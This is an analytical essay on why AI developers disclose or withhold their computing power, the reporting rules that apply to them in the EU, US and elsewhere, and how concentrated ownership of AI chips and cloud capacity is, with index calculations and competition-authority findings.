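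Site security is a poor explanation for hiding a company's total computing power, because the total doesn't reveal any locations. Companies also advertise their largest sites, and anyone can buy satellite images of them. Security is a reasonable ground for hiding floor plans or the details of a power supply.

Fear of local opposition probably affects what companies disclose about individual sites. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued to stop The Oregonian newspaper from obtaining records of how much water Google's data centres there used, which Google regarded as a trade secret. After a settlement, the city released figures showing that Google had used more than a quarter of the city's water. The case is good evidence of secrecy about resources that matter to residents, but a local campaign would have little use for the number of chips a company has worldwide.

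A developer might also withhold compute figures to hide that it had crossed a legal threshold, though silence wouldn't remove its legal duty. This can't be the original reason for the secrecy, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's compute before the European Union or the United States had adopted any such threshold. Meta was also willing to state in July 2024 that its largest Llama 3.1 model had taken 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, nearly four times the EU threshold. Fear of government action is a more convincing motive for Chinese developers, because listing their chips could expose smuggling or lead US officials to close a legal route to rented compute.

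### Why companies sometimes publish figures

The need for money can make a company more open. OpenAI depends on investors to pay for its growth, and it has published its capacity in gigawatts and told investors how far behind Anthropic was. Compute also attracts researchers, who need chips for their experiments. In July 2025, while Meta was hiring for its new AI laboratory, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the laboratory would have "by far the greatest compute per researcher", but he gave no figure that anyone could check.

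Business customers may want to know how a supplier built its model, because they take on some of its risks. Wan and colleagues suggest this as one reason companies that sell mainly to businesses scored higher. IBM and Writer also had low costs to report. IBM put its model's total cost at $10 million, and Writer put its own at $7–8 million, including about $6 million for compute. Low figures can be good publicity, as DeepSeek found with its $5.6 million training run.

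If companies publish only flattering figures, those figures are a biased sample. In theory, the bias should correct itself. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 that when disclosure is free and honest, nearly everyone ends up disclosing, because others treat silence as bad news. Suppose five developers have 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units of compute. Outsiders who know only the average would guess 6 for each, so the developers with 8 and 10 gain by publishing. Outsiders then guess 4 for the remaining three, so the developer with 6 gains by publishing too. The guess for the last two falls to 3, so the developer with 4 also publishes, and only the smallest stays silent.

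That has not happened with AI compute. Google probably owns more than anyone else and does not publish its total. Disclosure must have some drawback for Google, or Google must see little benefit in it, perhaps because investors can already see its spending in its accounts. A company's silence is not good evidence that it has few chips. In the example, if only the two largest developers published, their average would be 9, while the true average was 6. An analyst who assumed that the other companies were similar would overestimate the total by half.

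### What two stock listings revealed

A stock listing can force a company to publish figures it would otherwise keep private. MiniMax and Z.ai, the two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, had to report what they spent on research compute. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion on research compute in 2024, about 35 times as much as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai.

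The spending figures also give a rough idea of how many chips the companies rented for research. At the $1.50–3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu assume for an H800, MiniMax's spending would pay for about 5,400 to 10,700 chips running all year, and Z.ai's for about 8,200 to 16,400. These are averages, and both companies were growing, so they may have had more chips by the end of the year.

The documents cover different things for each company. MiniMax used only cloud services for its research, so its figure should include nearly all of its research compute. Z.ai also owned and leased some equipment, but its figure covers only fees paid to outside suppliers. Neither figure includes the compute that served customers, and neither company reported how much computation went into each model. Denain and Wu could only narrow the training cost of one MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, to between $5 million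 and $51 million.

Listing documents have their own selection bias, because they cover only companies that want to sell shares to the public. DeepSeek, which belongs to the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, has not had to publish anything similar.

### Who must report what

Legal duties could correct some of this bias, because they apply whether or not the figures are flattering. The main ones differ widely in what they cover:

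| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose AI models | Computation used to train each model | EU AI Office and national authorities, on request | A list of the models with "systemic risk" |
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | Companies with very large clusters, and developers of the largest models | Location and computing power of each cluster, and training activities | US Commerce Department | Nothing |
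| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Safety plans, model reports and incidents | The public and a state office | Safety plans and model reports, with no compute figures required |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of such models with revenue over $500 million | Safety plans and incidents | The public and a state office | Safety plans, with no compute figures required |
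| US securities and accounting rules | Listed companies | Revenue from each customer that provides at least 10% of the total | Investors | The amounts, often without names |
| EU energy rules | Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power | Power capacity, electricity and water use | An EU database | National and EU totals |
| US chip rule of November 2026 | Chip exporters and data centres outside the United States | Licence applications for serving certain foreign companies | US Commerce Department | Nothing about individual applications |

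### Rules about training runs

The EU AI Act (2024) requires developers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the computational resources used for training (such as the number of floating-point operations), the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. Developers that release a model under a free and open licence are exempt, unless the model is one with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models.

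The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The count is cumulative, so it includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The count covers a single model and excludes the compute that serves customers or trains the company's other models.

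Wan and colleagues note that the Act requires little public disclosure from these developers. A voluntary code of practice encourages them to consider publishing some of their documentation, and seven of the 13 companies in the Index had fully signed it. Fines became possible in August 2026, but a company can meet its duty on training compute without publishing anything.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, again counting those used in later modifications to the model. Before releasing a model above the threshold, a developer must publish a report with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's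 Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These duties depend on the compute threshold, but the law does not require anyone to publish the amount of compute, so readers can infer at most that a model passed the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train their largest models, but lawmakers later replaced that spending test with one based on revenue.

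### The US duty to report clusters

The United States did briefly have a reporting duty aimed at hardware. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Until the department set its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second.

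In H100s, the computing threshold is:

10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500 chips

That threshold assumes the H100's 8-bit speed. The order did not specify a number format. At 16 bits the chip is half as fast, so the threshold would be about 101,000 H100s. Colossus 2 now has about 29 times the 8-bit threshold.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on clusters and training runs, including those planned for the next six months. The proposal raised the network-speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and specified that computing power should be measured without sparsity. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to qualify and estimated that reporting would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on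 20 January 2025.

Even if the duty had survived, it would have missed some large holdings. A company with twenty separate clusters of 40,000 H100s each would have had 800,000 in total, but no single cluster above the threshold. It was also unclear who "possessed" a rented cluster. Oracle, OpenAI or both might have had to report the one at Abilene.

A separate proposal in January 2024 would have required US cloud companies to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could be used for malicious hacking. The reports would have revealed some users of rented compute, but only foreign ones.

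### Rules about customers, energy and exports

US accounting rules require a company to disclose when one customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, and how much that customer pays, but not the customer's name. CoreWeave's listing documents named Microsoft as the source of 62% of the company's revenue in 2024. Nvidia usually gives a customer's percentage without the name.

The 10% rule reveals less as a seller grows. With Nvidia's quarterly revenue at $115.8 billion, a customer could spend $11 billion in a quarter without reaching the threshold, enough to buy about 220,000 GPUs at $50,000 each. That customer might also be a server assembler rather than the company that will use the GPUs.

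The EU's energy rules come closer to a census of data centres. Since 2024, operators with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power, enough for about 345 H100s, have had to report their power capacity, electricity use and other figures every year. Sites used only for defence or civil protection are exempt. The EU must keep figures for individual data centres confidential, but it publishes totals for each country and for the EU as a whole. The reports also don't separate AI chips from ordinary computers. They could help officials plan electricity supplies, but the public can't use them to work out any company's AI compute.

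In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its chip rules to some rented compute with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Since 2009, BIS had held that providing cloud computing was not an export. Chinese companies could therefore legally rent chips abroad that they could not buy, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the site will provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

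According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 (1,979 × 8), so the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

About 300 B200s would also reach the threshold, which is far below the 50,500 H100s in the 2023 order. The rule counts data centres together if they are linked closely enough to work as one, so an operator can't avoid it simply by spreading a customer's chips over several of them. The rule exempts compute for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

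If a data centre starts serving such a company above the threshold after the sale, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain one. Suppliers and operators must also check who owns their customers. The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

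BIS should therefore learn a good deal about who rents chips abroad. But US law generally keeps licensing information confidential, and the rule does not cover chips installed in the United States, where most of the largest AI data centres are. The rule's details may change, because the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already begun to ask about remote users of chips sold to China. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* allowed it to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that an exporter must give BIS a list of planned remote users in China and certain other countries. The exporter must also show that the total computing power of the chips it sends will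 be no more than half that of the chips it ships to US customers for use in the United States. The second condition gives the government sales totals that would be useful to outside analysts.

The November rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for chip exports worldwide. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes a similar requirement for exporting the parameters of some models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Export Compliance Daily, one exception would have let most buyers outside embargoed countries receive chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP a year. That is about 1,700 H100s. To apply the limit, suppliers would have had to track how much each buyer bought that year, but not how much it held in total.

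### Why training thresholds miss total holdings

The AI laws in force mostly ask how much computation went into a model. That says little about how much compute a company has, because a large holder and a fairly small one can both pass the same threshold:

time to reach threshold = operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

At 40% utilisation, a company with 10,000 H100s would need about 15 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and 146 days to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶. A company with a million H100s would need about 3.5 hours and 35 hours. Both companies would have the same duties, although one has a hundred times as much compute.

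A company that only rents out chips may not have to report anything under these laws. Oracle could own more than a million H100e without training a model above either threshold. A developer that uses most of its chips to serve customers would report only the computation used to train its models. The energy rules cover owners like Oracle, but only at sites in the EU, and the export rules apply to chips abroad.

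### Should companies have to report their holdings?

The first argument for a reporting duty is that other sources of compute figures are poor. Epoch AI, for example, has to guess what share of Google's chips DeepMind uses, while Google could answer from its own records. Requiring companies to report on the same date and in the same unit would also remove the bias that comes from their publishing only when it suits them. If BIS's estimate for its 2024 proposal was about right, the paperwork would cost very little compared with the hardware.

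The objection that disclosure would help competitors is weaker for a company's total compute than for details of particular models, and confidential reporting would weaken it further. Governments already handle secret commercial information in export licences and tax returns. A central list of every large cluster would still be a tempting target for spies and hackers. Reporting company totals without exact locations would reduce that risk but make it harder for officials to check the reports against real sites.

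Another objection is that the number of chips is a poor measure of danger. Meta uses many of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements, while a smaller developer might use all of its chips to train one very capable model. Laws about training runs and model testing are better suited to finding risky models. The objection doesn't apply to a reporting duty meant to measure who controls compute, so lawmakers should say which purpose they have in mind.

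Publishing the figures could also weaken competition. If a few cloud companies knew each other's spare capacity, they might find it easier to keep prices high without an agreement. Delaying publication by a year would help, since the stock of compute is growing so fast that old figures would have little commercial value. Publishing only a combined total, as the EU does for energy, would protect companies less than it seems, because there are so few large holders that each could subtract its own holdings and learn roughly what its rivals have.

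The hardest part would be deciding who reports. If only owners had to, OpenAI, which owns few chips, would hardly appear. If both owners and renters reported, officials who added their figures together would count some chips twice. A workable rule would require owners to report their chips and largest tenants, and major renters to report separately the capacity they control. Leased systems such as Anthropic's TPUs would need a separate rule. The threshold for reporting would also need regular revision, because one that covered only a few clusters in 2023 would cover many more today.

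## Whether concentrated compute weakens competition

Competition authorities usually measure concentration first, then look separately for harm. A register of holdings would help with the first step by showing how unevenly the world's AI chips are distributed among companies. Authorities would need other evidence to determine whether the largest owners charge too much or keep new AI developers out of the market.

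### Calculating the index at three layers

The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

On the index, a monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Squaring the shares gives large firms disproportionate weight. A company with 20% of a market adds 400 points, while twenty companies with 1% each add 20 in total. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

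Epoch AI doesn't publish this index for compute, but its estimates for the end of 2025 are enough to calculate one. Google had about 25% of the world's AI compute, Microsoft 17.5% and Oracle 5%. Amazon and Meta had about 12.5% and 11%, too close to rank with confidence. These five shares give:

25² + 17.5² + 12.5² + 11² + 5² ≈ 1,234

CoreWeave's 3.9% adds 15 points and xAI's 2.8% adds 8. The other owners are small, so the total is probably between 1,250 and 1,300.

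Among chip designers, Nvidia's 65% share contributes 4,225 points and Google's 18% contributes 324. If Amazon, AMD and Huawei split the remaining 17% equally, the total is about 4,650. The estimates are also consistent with shares of 66% for Nvidia and 20% for Google, which would raise the total to about 4,800.

The third calculation treats the five largest frontier developers as if they were the whole market. OpenAI then has 28% of their combined compute, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta's laboratory 16% and SpaceXAI 10%.

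| Market | HHI, end of 2025 | Equal-sized firms with the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of AI compute | 1,250–1,300 | about 8 |
| Designers of AI chips | about 4,650 | about 2 |
| The five frontier developers alone | about 2,200 | between 4 and 5 |

Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. Chip design is far above that threshold, and ownership is well below it. Even if Google's true share were 30%, the owners' index would be only about 1,470. The five developers would not have counted as highly concentrated under the 2010 guidelines, which set the threshold at 2,500.

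Regulators designed these thresholds to screen mergers. When firms with shares of *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*. The US agencies presume harm if the index rises by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. If Google bought Oracle, the index for owners would rise by 250 (2 × 25 × 5), but only to about 1,530. The agencies also presume harm if the index rises by more than 100 points and the merged firm has over 30% of the market. Google and Oracle together would have 30%, right at that limit.

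### How the choice of market changes the result

A market of five firms cannot score below 2,000 (5 × 20²) on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, so one that contains only the five largest developers will always look highly concentrated. When their shares are measured against the roughly 16 million H100e running worldwide, these developers contribute only about 330 points. Counting all the other work that Google and Meta do on their own chips would add roughly 200 points.

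The owners' index also changes if it covers only chips for rent. If Meta rents out nothing, Google rents out half its chips and everyone else rents out all of theirs, the index falls to about 1,150. It falls because fewer of the largest owner's chips are counted, though narrowing a market often raises the index.

Geography has a bigger effect. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives cloud computing an index of 1,410. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked only at the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area, and separated raw computing services from the software tools that run on them. Its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) found that Microsoft and Amazon each had 30–40% of the raw computing market in 2024, and Google 5–10%. Even the bottom of those ranges gives an index of 1,825, and the top about 3,300. Whether the cloud business is highly concentrated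 therefore depends on which reasonable definition of the market is used.

Akimitsu argues that the debate about competition in AI focuses on the wrong layers. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150 for concentration, while high-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, advanced chip packaging 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips 10,000. These suppliers are mostly outside the United States, so US antitrust law can do little about them. They also limit what regulators could achieve by spreading the hyperscalers' chips among more owners, because the same few factories would still determine how many chips exist.

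*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) reports an index of 0.054, or 540 on the usual scale, which appears to contradict all of these figures. The researchers' software searched the web for documents about 36 developers of AI models, then used a language model to extract the relationships the documents described. The resulting dataset covers about 13,000 documents and 9,700 organisations, including chip makers, investors, universities and government bodies.

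The index counts relationships instead of sales, so Anthropic's multibillion-dollar rental from SpaceX and a small software partnership can each count as one link. It also combines companies that don't compete, and Cen and colleagues acknowledge that public documents omit private deals. A score of 540 shows that many organisations have documented ties to AI, but not that compute is less concentrated than the other calculations suggest.

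### Does concentration mean market power?

Economists disagree about how much to infer from any of these scores. Market power is the ability to keep prices above the competitive level, or quality below it, without losing too many customers. In Akimitsu's literature review, one group of studies links market power to rising concentration in the United States. De Loecker and colleagues estimated that average prices rose from 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61%. Grullon and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of US industries had become more concentrated since the late 1990s, with higher margins and no matching gain in efficiency.

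Other economists think that inference is unreliable. Carl Shapiro argues that a firm may gain share because it is more efficient, and that national figures often don't match any market in which customers choose between sellers. Benkard and colleagues found that in narrowly defined product markets, the median concentration index fell between 1994 and 2019. The dispute is about how to define the market and why concentration rose. Akimitsu thinks defining the market is less of a problem for AI's supply chain, because each layer is a single step that buyers can't avoid.

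The reasons for concentration differ between the layers of AI compute. Google's 25% share comes more from designing a good chip early than from buying rivals or shutting them out. High prices are also ambiguous evidence of market power. GPU rental prices jumped in early 2026, but the industry was adding chips as fast as its suppliers could make them. Firms that use market power to raise prices usually hold back supply, so a surge in demand better explains the increase.

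The evidence of market power is stronger for Nvidia. SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia's GB200 costs much more to own and run than Google's TPU v7. Nvidia could hardly sustain that gap if its customers could switch freely. Many can't, because their software depends on Nvidia's chips and because Google's chips are also in short supply.

### The cost of entry

Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 1, a large site with computing power equivalent to 276,000 H100s, at $12.9 billion. Few new companies could raise that much, but an AI developer can rent computing power instead. At 40% utilisation, training GPT-6 Astra would take about 330 million H100-hours. At $1.70 per H100-hour, about the rate OpenAI paid in 2025, that comes to $560 million.

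If the final training run accounted for 10–23% of a newcomer's research compute spending, as it did at the developers Denain and Wu studied, the newcomer would need to spend about $2.4–5.6 billion on compute before it had a comparable model to sell. This is a high barrier, but most of it comes from the amount of calculation involved and would remain even if a hundred companies owned the chips.

Concentration matters more for companies that want to rent out compute. The CMA found that cloud providers must spend heavily on assets whose cost they can't recover if they leave the market, and that the largest providers have lower average costs. Customers also prefer suppliers with a wide range of services. Large investments by existing providers can benefit customers while discouraging other companies from entering the market.

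Several companies have entered the market anyway. CoreWeave has grown quickly, and Nvidia's data centre revenue has risen faster outside its hyperscale group than within it. xAI started converting an old Electrolux factory into Colossus 1 in April 2024 and had the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips running there by early September, so a well-funded newcomer can evidently build a leading site in under five months.

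The neoclouds' growth shows that entry is possible, but developers have fewer independent suppliers to choose from than that growth suggests. Microsoft provided most of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. The chips it rented added to a hyperscaler's capacity and were not available to developers looking for an alternative to Microsoft.

### Cloud owners that compete with their tenants

Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent chips to companies whose AI models compete with their own. A cloud provider could weaken such a rival, a strategy economists call foreclosure, by charging it more when a contract ends, offering it older chips, or giving its own AI lab new chips first. The rival's models would then arrive later or cost more, and some of its customers would move to the provider's models.

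Whether foreclosure pays depends on what the owner gives up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenant pays $10 billion a year in rent, of which $3 billion is profit for the owner. The tenant uses the chips to earn $20 billion from its own customers. If the owner refuses to renew, a fraction *d* of that business moves to the owner's models, on which it makes a 50% profit. Refusing pays if:

d × $20 billion × 50% > $3 billion

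The owner would have to win more than 30% of the tenant's business. That may be difficult when several other developers are competing for the same customers. But the calculation assumes the owner loses the whole $3 billion. During a shortage, it could rent the chips to someone else at a similar price, so turning the tenant away would cost it very little. The owner's interest in keeping a good customer therefore protects the tenant least when compute is scarce.

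The best-documented example of this behaviour concerns software. The CMA found that Amazon and Google can pay Microsoft more for products such as Windows Server than some of Microsoft's own cloud customers do, and that Microsoft keeps certain products off its rivals' clouds. It concluded that these practices reduce competition and that estimates of Amazon's and Google's profit margins were consistent with partial foreclosure. This shows that a cloud company may use its control of one product to weaken its rivals in the market for another, but it is not direct evidence about AI chips.

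Google, however, has supplied Anthropic, a direct competitor of DeepMind, with large numbers of TPUs and helped to guarantee the rent on some of Anthropic's data centres. So far, Google appears to have valued Anthropic's business, and having a second large user for its chips, more than any advantage from denying a rival compute.

### Preferential supply

A supplier can also favour some customers through price or the order of delivery. Hyperscalers get a fairly small discount of 5–10% on Nvidia servers, and a place in the queue can be worth more. Nvidia set chips aside for xAI's Colossus 2 before xAI had raised the money to buy them, and it might not have done so for a less favoured buyer.

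Akimitsu argues that access to an input generally matters more than its price. Gallium, for example, is a tiny part of a chip's cost, so even a large price rise would barely affect buyers, while losing the supply could stop production. AI developers are more exposed to price increases because compute is their main expense. Anthropic's compute bill exceeded its revenue in 2025, so either a much higher price or a long delay could do serious damage.

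Favouritism may also make ownership of chips less concentrated. Google and Amazon design chips that compete with Nvidia's, which gives Nvidia a reason to help neoclouds and independent developers grow. Helping them may keep Nvidia's own position in chip design strong.

### Investments that return as cloud spending

Cloud companies have also invested in AI developers that rent computing power from them. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply information about these deals. A year later, FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

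The FTC's staff found that the cloud companies received shares in the developers or rights to part of their revenue, along with some rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services. In return they received discounted compute, and the partners exchanged technical and business information.

The staff were concerned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to obtain compute and skilled engineers, make it more expensive for the developers involved to switch cloud providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that other firms lack. The staff did not conclude that any of the companies had broken the law.

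An example with invented numbers shows how a cloud company gains from such a deal. It invests $5 billion in a developer, which must spend $4 billion of the money on the investor's cloud. Providing those services costs the cloud company $2.4 billion. Its net outlay is:

$5 billion − $4 billion + $2.4 billion = $3.4 billion

An ordinary investor would have to pay the full $5 billion for the same shares. The cloud company can therefore outbid other investors, and it also records $4 billion of revenue. A small cloud provider without $5 billion to invest can't make the same offer, even if its chips are cheaper. The advantage shrinks when the cloud company could easily have rented the chips to someone else, because it gives up that revenue to serve the developer.

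Such arrangements also helped OpenAI and Anthropic by giving them money and chips when neither had enough revenue to buy compute on this scale. The CMA reviewed all three partnerships in 2024 and 2025 and decided that none qualified for a merger investigation. In its separate cloud inquiry, it found that free credits for new cloud customers were not harming competition at the time, though they could if their value grew.

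The two developers have also become less dependent on their first partners since the FTC collected its evidence. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's compute, and that October it gave up its right of first refusal. OpenAI now also rents compute from Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX.

For the largest developers, this weakens the FTC staff's concern about switching costs. Smaller developers may find it harder to switch. The CMA found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers change provider in a year, and that even large customers who use several clouds tend to spend most of their money with one. Adapting software to run on Trainiums, TPUs and Nvidia chips also takes engineers, and a small developer may not have any to spare.

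### Long contracts

Large developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI reserve chips years in advance, which can leave little for anyone else. A newcomer has to compete for the remaining capacity or sign its own contract, and the supplier will want evidence that it can pay.

Buying compute at short notice is expensive. Google's rental from SpaceX costs about three and a half times the price per GPU-hour that SemiAnalysis found for long contracts a year earlier. The comparison is rough because the contracts differ in more than their length. At the same ratio, a final training run that costs $560 million on a long contract would cost almost $2 billion.

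The CMA examined a similar practice in ordinary cloud services, discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount. It found no harm to competition, because rival providers could profitably match the offers. That conclusion doesn't transfer easily to AI chips, because a reservation for 100,000 chips makes them unavailable to everyone else, while a spending commitment leaves rival providers free to serve other customers.

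But many of the chips would not exist without the contracts. The investors who financed Anthropic's leased TPUs relied on its future payments, and lenders to data centre projects want similar assurance. A rule against long contracts could therefore reduce the supply of compute. The contracts are most likely to harm competition when they tie up existing chips or scarce factory output, and least likely to when they pay for capacity that nobody would otherwise have built.

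### What the Colossus 1 rental shows

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data center from SpaceX, whose AI division competes with Anthropic. Anthropic said it would get more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 GPUs. The deal is one of the clearest tests of whether owners of compute shut out their rivals.

The deal looks like good evidence of an open market, because SpaceX accepted Anthropic's money when it could have kept the chips for its own models or left them unused to hold back a stronger competitor. Refusing would have been very expensive for SpaceX. At $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic's payments would equal the site's estimated capital cost in a little over ten months, though they may also cover chips that Anthropic uses at Colossus 2.

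However, the choice was easier for SpaceX because it had newer and more efficient chips at Colossus 2, so it could give up an older site and still keep most of its compute. The rental is therefore weaker evidence of what SpaceX would do if its own laboratory needed every chip.

Anthropic depends on the agreement too. Either company can end it with 90 days' notice, and replacing 340 megawatts of compute in three months would be hard during a shortage. That capacity is equal to almost a quarter of the 1.4 gigawatts attributed to Anthropic at the end of 2025, but only about 7% of the 5 gigawatts reported for 2026, so losing Colossus 1 would hurt Anthropic but not cripple it.

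The notice period gives SpaceX some power over Anthropic, but Anthropic has similar power over SpaceX, which would lose up to $15 billion a year if the rental ended. The rental is therefore better evidence of a working market than of one-sided dependence. But that market is for very large customers, and the rental is little evidence of whether developers that can't pay hundreds of millions of dollars a month can find compute.

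### The UK and EU cloud inquiries

British and European authorities have gone further than the FTC, but their cases are about cloud services in general. The CMA concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well. It found that Microsoft and Amazon had significant market power and had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. As an illustration, the CMA calculated that prices 5% above the competitive level would cost UK customers about £500 million a year.

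The inquiry group recommended investigating whether Microsoft and Amazon should have "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose rules on how they treat customers and rivals. The CMA's board chose not to open the investigations. According to the law firm Macfarlanes' commentary *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, the board cited changes the two companies had made since the inquiry, including lower fees for moving data out of their clouds.

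The CMA accepted voluntary commitments from AWS and Microsoft in March 2026 and reviewed them in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud*, reports that both companies had dropped fees for customers who switch and had connected their data centres directly to rivals', starting with Google's. The CMA wanted them to make it easier for customers to manage logins across clouds and move whole systems from one cloud to another. It began collecting evidence on those problems on 19 November, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). It plans another update in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full cloud investigation.

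A separate case concerns Microsoft's software licences. The CMA has proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for its business software. The CMA must decide by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

The European Union has imposed binding duties on Amazon and Microsoft. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, a law that regulates very large digital platforms. They are the first cloud services to receive this status. In *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, the Commission cites their size, their leading position over nearly two decades and technical features that make it difficult for customers to leave. It adds that heavy investment in AI reinforces these advantages.

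The companies have six months to comply and risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, explains that neither had met the law's usual numerical tests, which include 45 million monthly users in the EU. Cloud companies sell mainly to businesses, so their individual users are hard to count. The Commission relied instead on a broader investigation of the two companies' market position.

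Two of the law's rules fit cloud services well. One forbids a gatekeeper from restricting users' ability to switch between software offered on its platform, and the other requires it to let them move their data continuously and in real time. Few of the other rules were written with cloud computing in mind, and the Commission is still investigating whether the law suits the sector. Faisal (2026), in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*, reports that Amazon will challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft objected to Google's omission.

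Neither set of remedies deals with who gets scarce AI chips. The CMA found that renting AI chips is not a substitute for ordinary cloud services, and that the customers who rent them are few and mostly AI developers. On the evidence it had in 2025, AI had not yet materially changed competition between clouds, though it might later. Its finding of market power therefore applies to ordinary cloud services. Extending it to AI compute would require separate evidence, and the market has grown enormously since the CMA collected its own.

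### How far behind open-weight models are

If concentrated compute kept competitors out, developers with much less of it should fall steadily further behind. One test is how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

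Chinese companies together probably owned less than a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, even counting smuggled chips. Yet one of them came so close, which suggests that a large stock of chips is not enough to keep rivals away for long. Customers also have a good deal of choice, as Akimitsu's index of 1,150 for model use reflects about a dozen providers.

The three-month gap is weaker evidence that concentrated compute does little harm to competition. Leading developers have unreleased models that are stronger than those they sell, so the gap in what laboratories can build may be wider. Copying a working approach takes less compute than discovering it, which helps followers keep up but does not enable them to lead. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, and the US rule of November 2026 could reduce their access.

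Downloading a model costs nothing, but running it for millions of users takes a lot of chips. Free models make developers compete harder on price while leaving customers dependent on whoever owns the hardware. *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, from the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of large technology companies, argues that this dependence makes Amazon, Microsoft and Google best placed to profit from AI, since demand for their clouds rises whichever developer succeeds. Developers can therefore compete intensely while compute owners still earn high returns.

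### Whether a bust would concentrate the industry further

Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that if demand for AI falls, dominant firms could absorb their weaker rivals, as happened after past railroad busts, unless regulators act first. On this view, a fall in demand could hurt newcomers even if it ended the shortage of computing power.

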